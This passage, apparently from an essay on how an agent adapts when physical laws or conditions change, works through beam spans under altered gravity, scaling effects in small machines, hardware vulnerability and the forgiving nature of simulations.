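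Engineering rules of thumb would also fail, but an agent that remembers where a rule came from can correct it with little work. Suppose a builder knows from experience that a certain kind of beam can safely span 10 metres under its own weight. The stress in the beam is proportional to gravity times the square of its length, so if gravity doubled, the safe span would shrink by a factor of √2, to about 7.1 metres. A builder who knew this formula would only have to change the value for gravity, while one who had only a table of safe spans would have to test beams again. But if the forces between atoms had also changed, the beam's strength would be different, and both builders would have to break some beams to measure it.

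A change that deep would probably harm the agent itself. Computer chips depend on how electrons behave in silicon, so a large enough change in electrical forces or quantum mechanics would stop them from working. A smaller change might corrupt the agent's calculations, including the ones it would use to detect the problem. A change in gravity alone would be less dangerous, since computers work on satellites in free fall.

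In practice, an agent is more likely to meet familiar laws in unfamiliar conditions than to meet new laws. If engineers make a machine ten times smaller in every dimension, its weight falls by a factor of 1,000 but its surface area by only 100. Forces that act on surfaces, such as the stickiness of a thin film of water, become ten times as strong relative to weight. Rules of thumb about which forces to ignore no longer hold, even though the laws are the same. A new material can cause similar trouble, because its properties follow from known laws whose equations take too much computation to solve exactly.

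Simulations are the main exception, because their designers can change the laws completely without affecting the computer that runs the agent. Mistakes in simulations also usually do little lasting harm. Some ARC-AGI-3 games include an undo button, and Dubey's players could start again after each death. A robot that breaks its only sample of a new material can't undo the mistake or start again.
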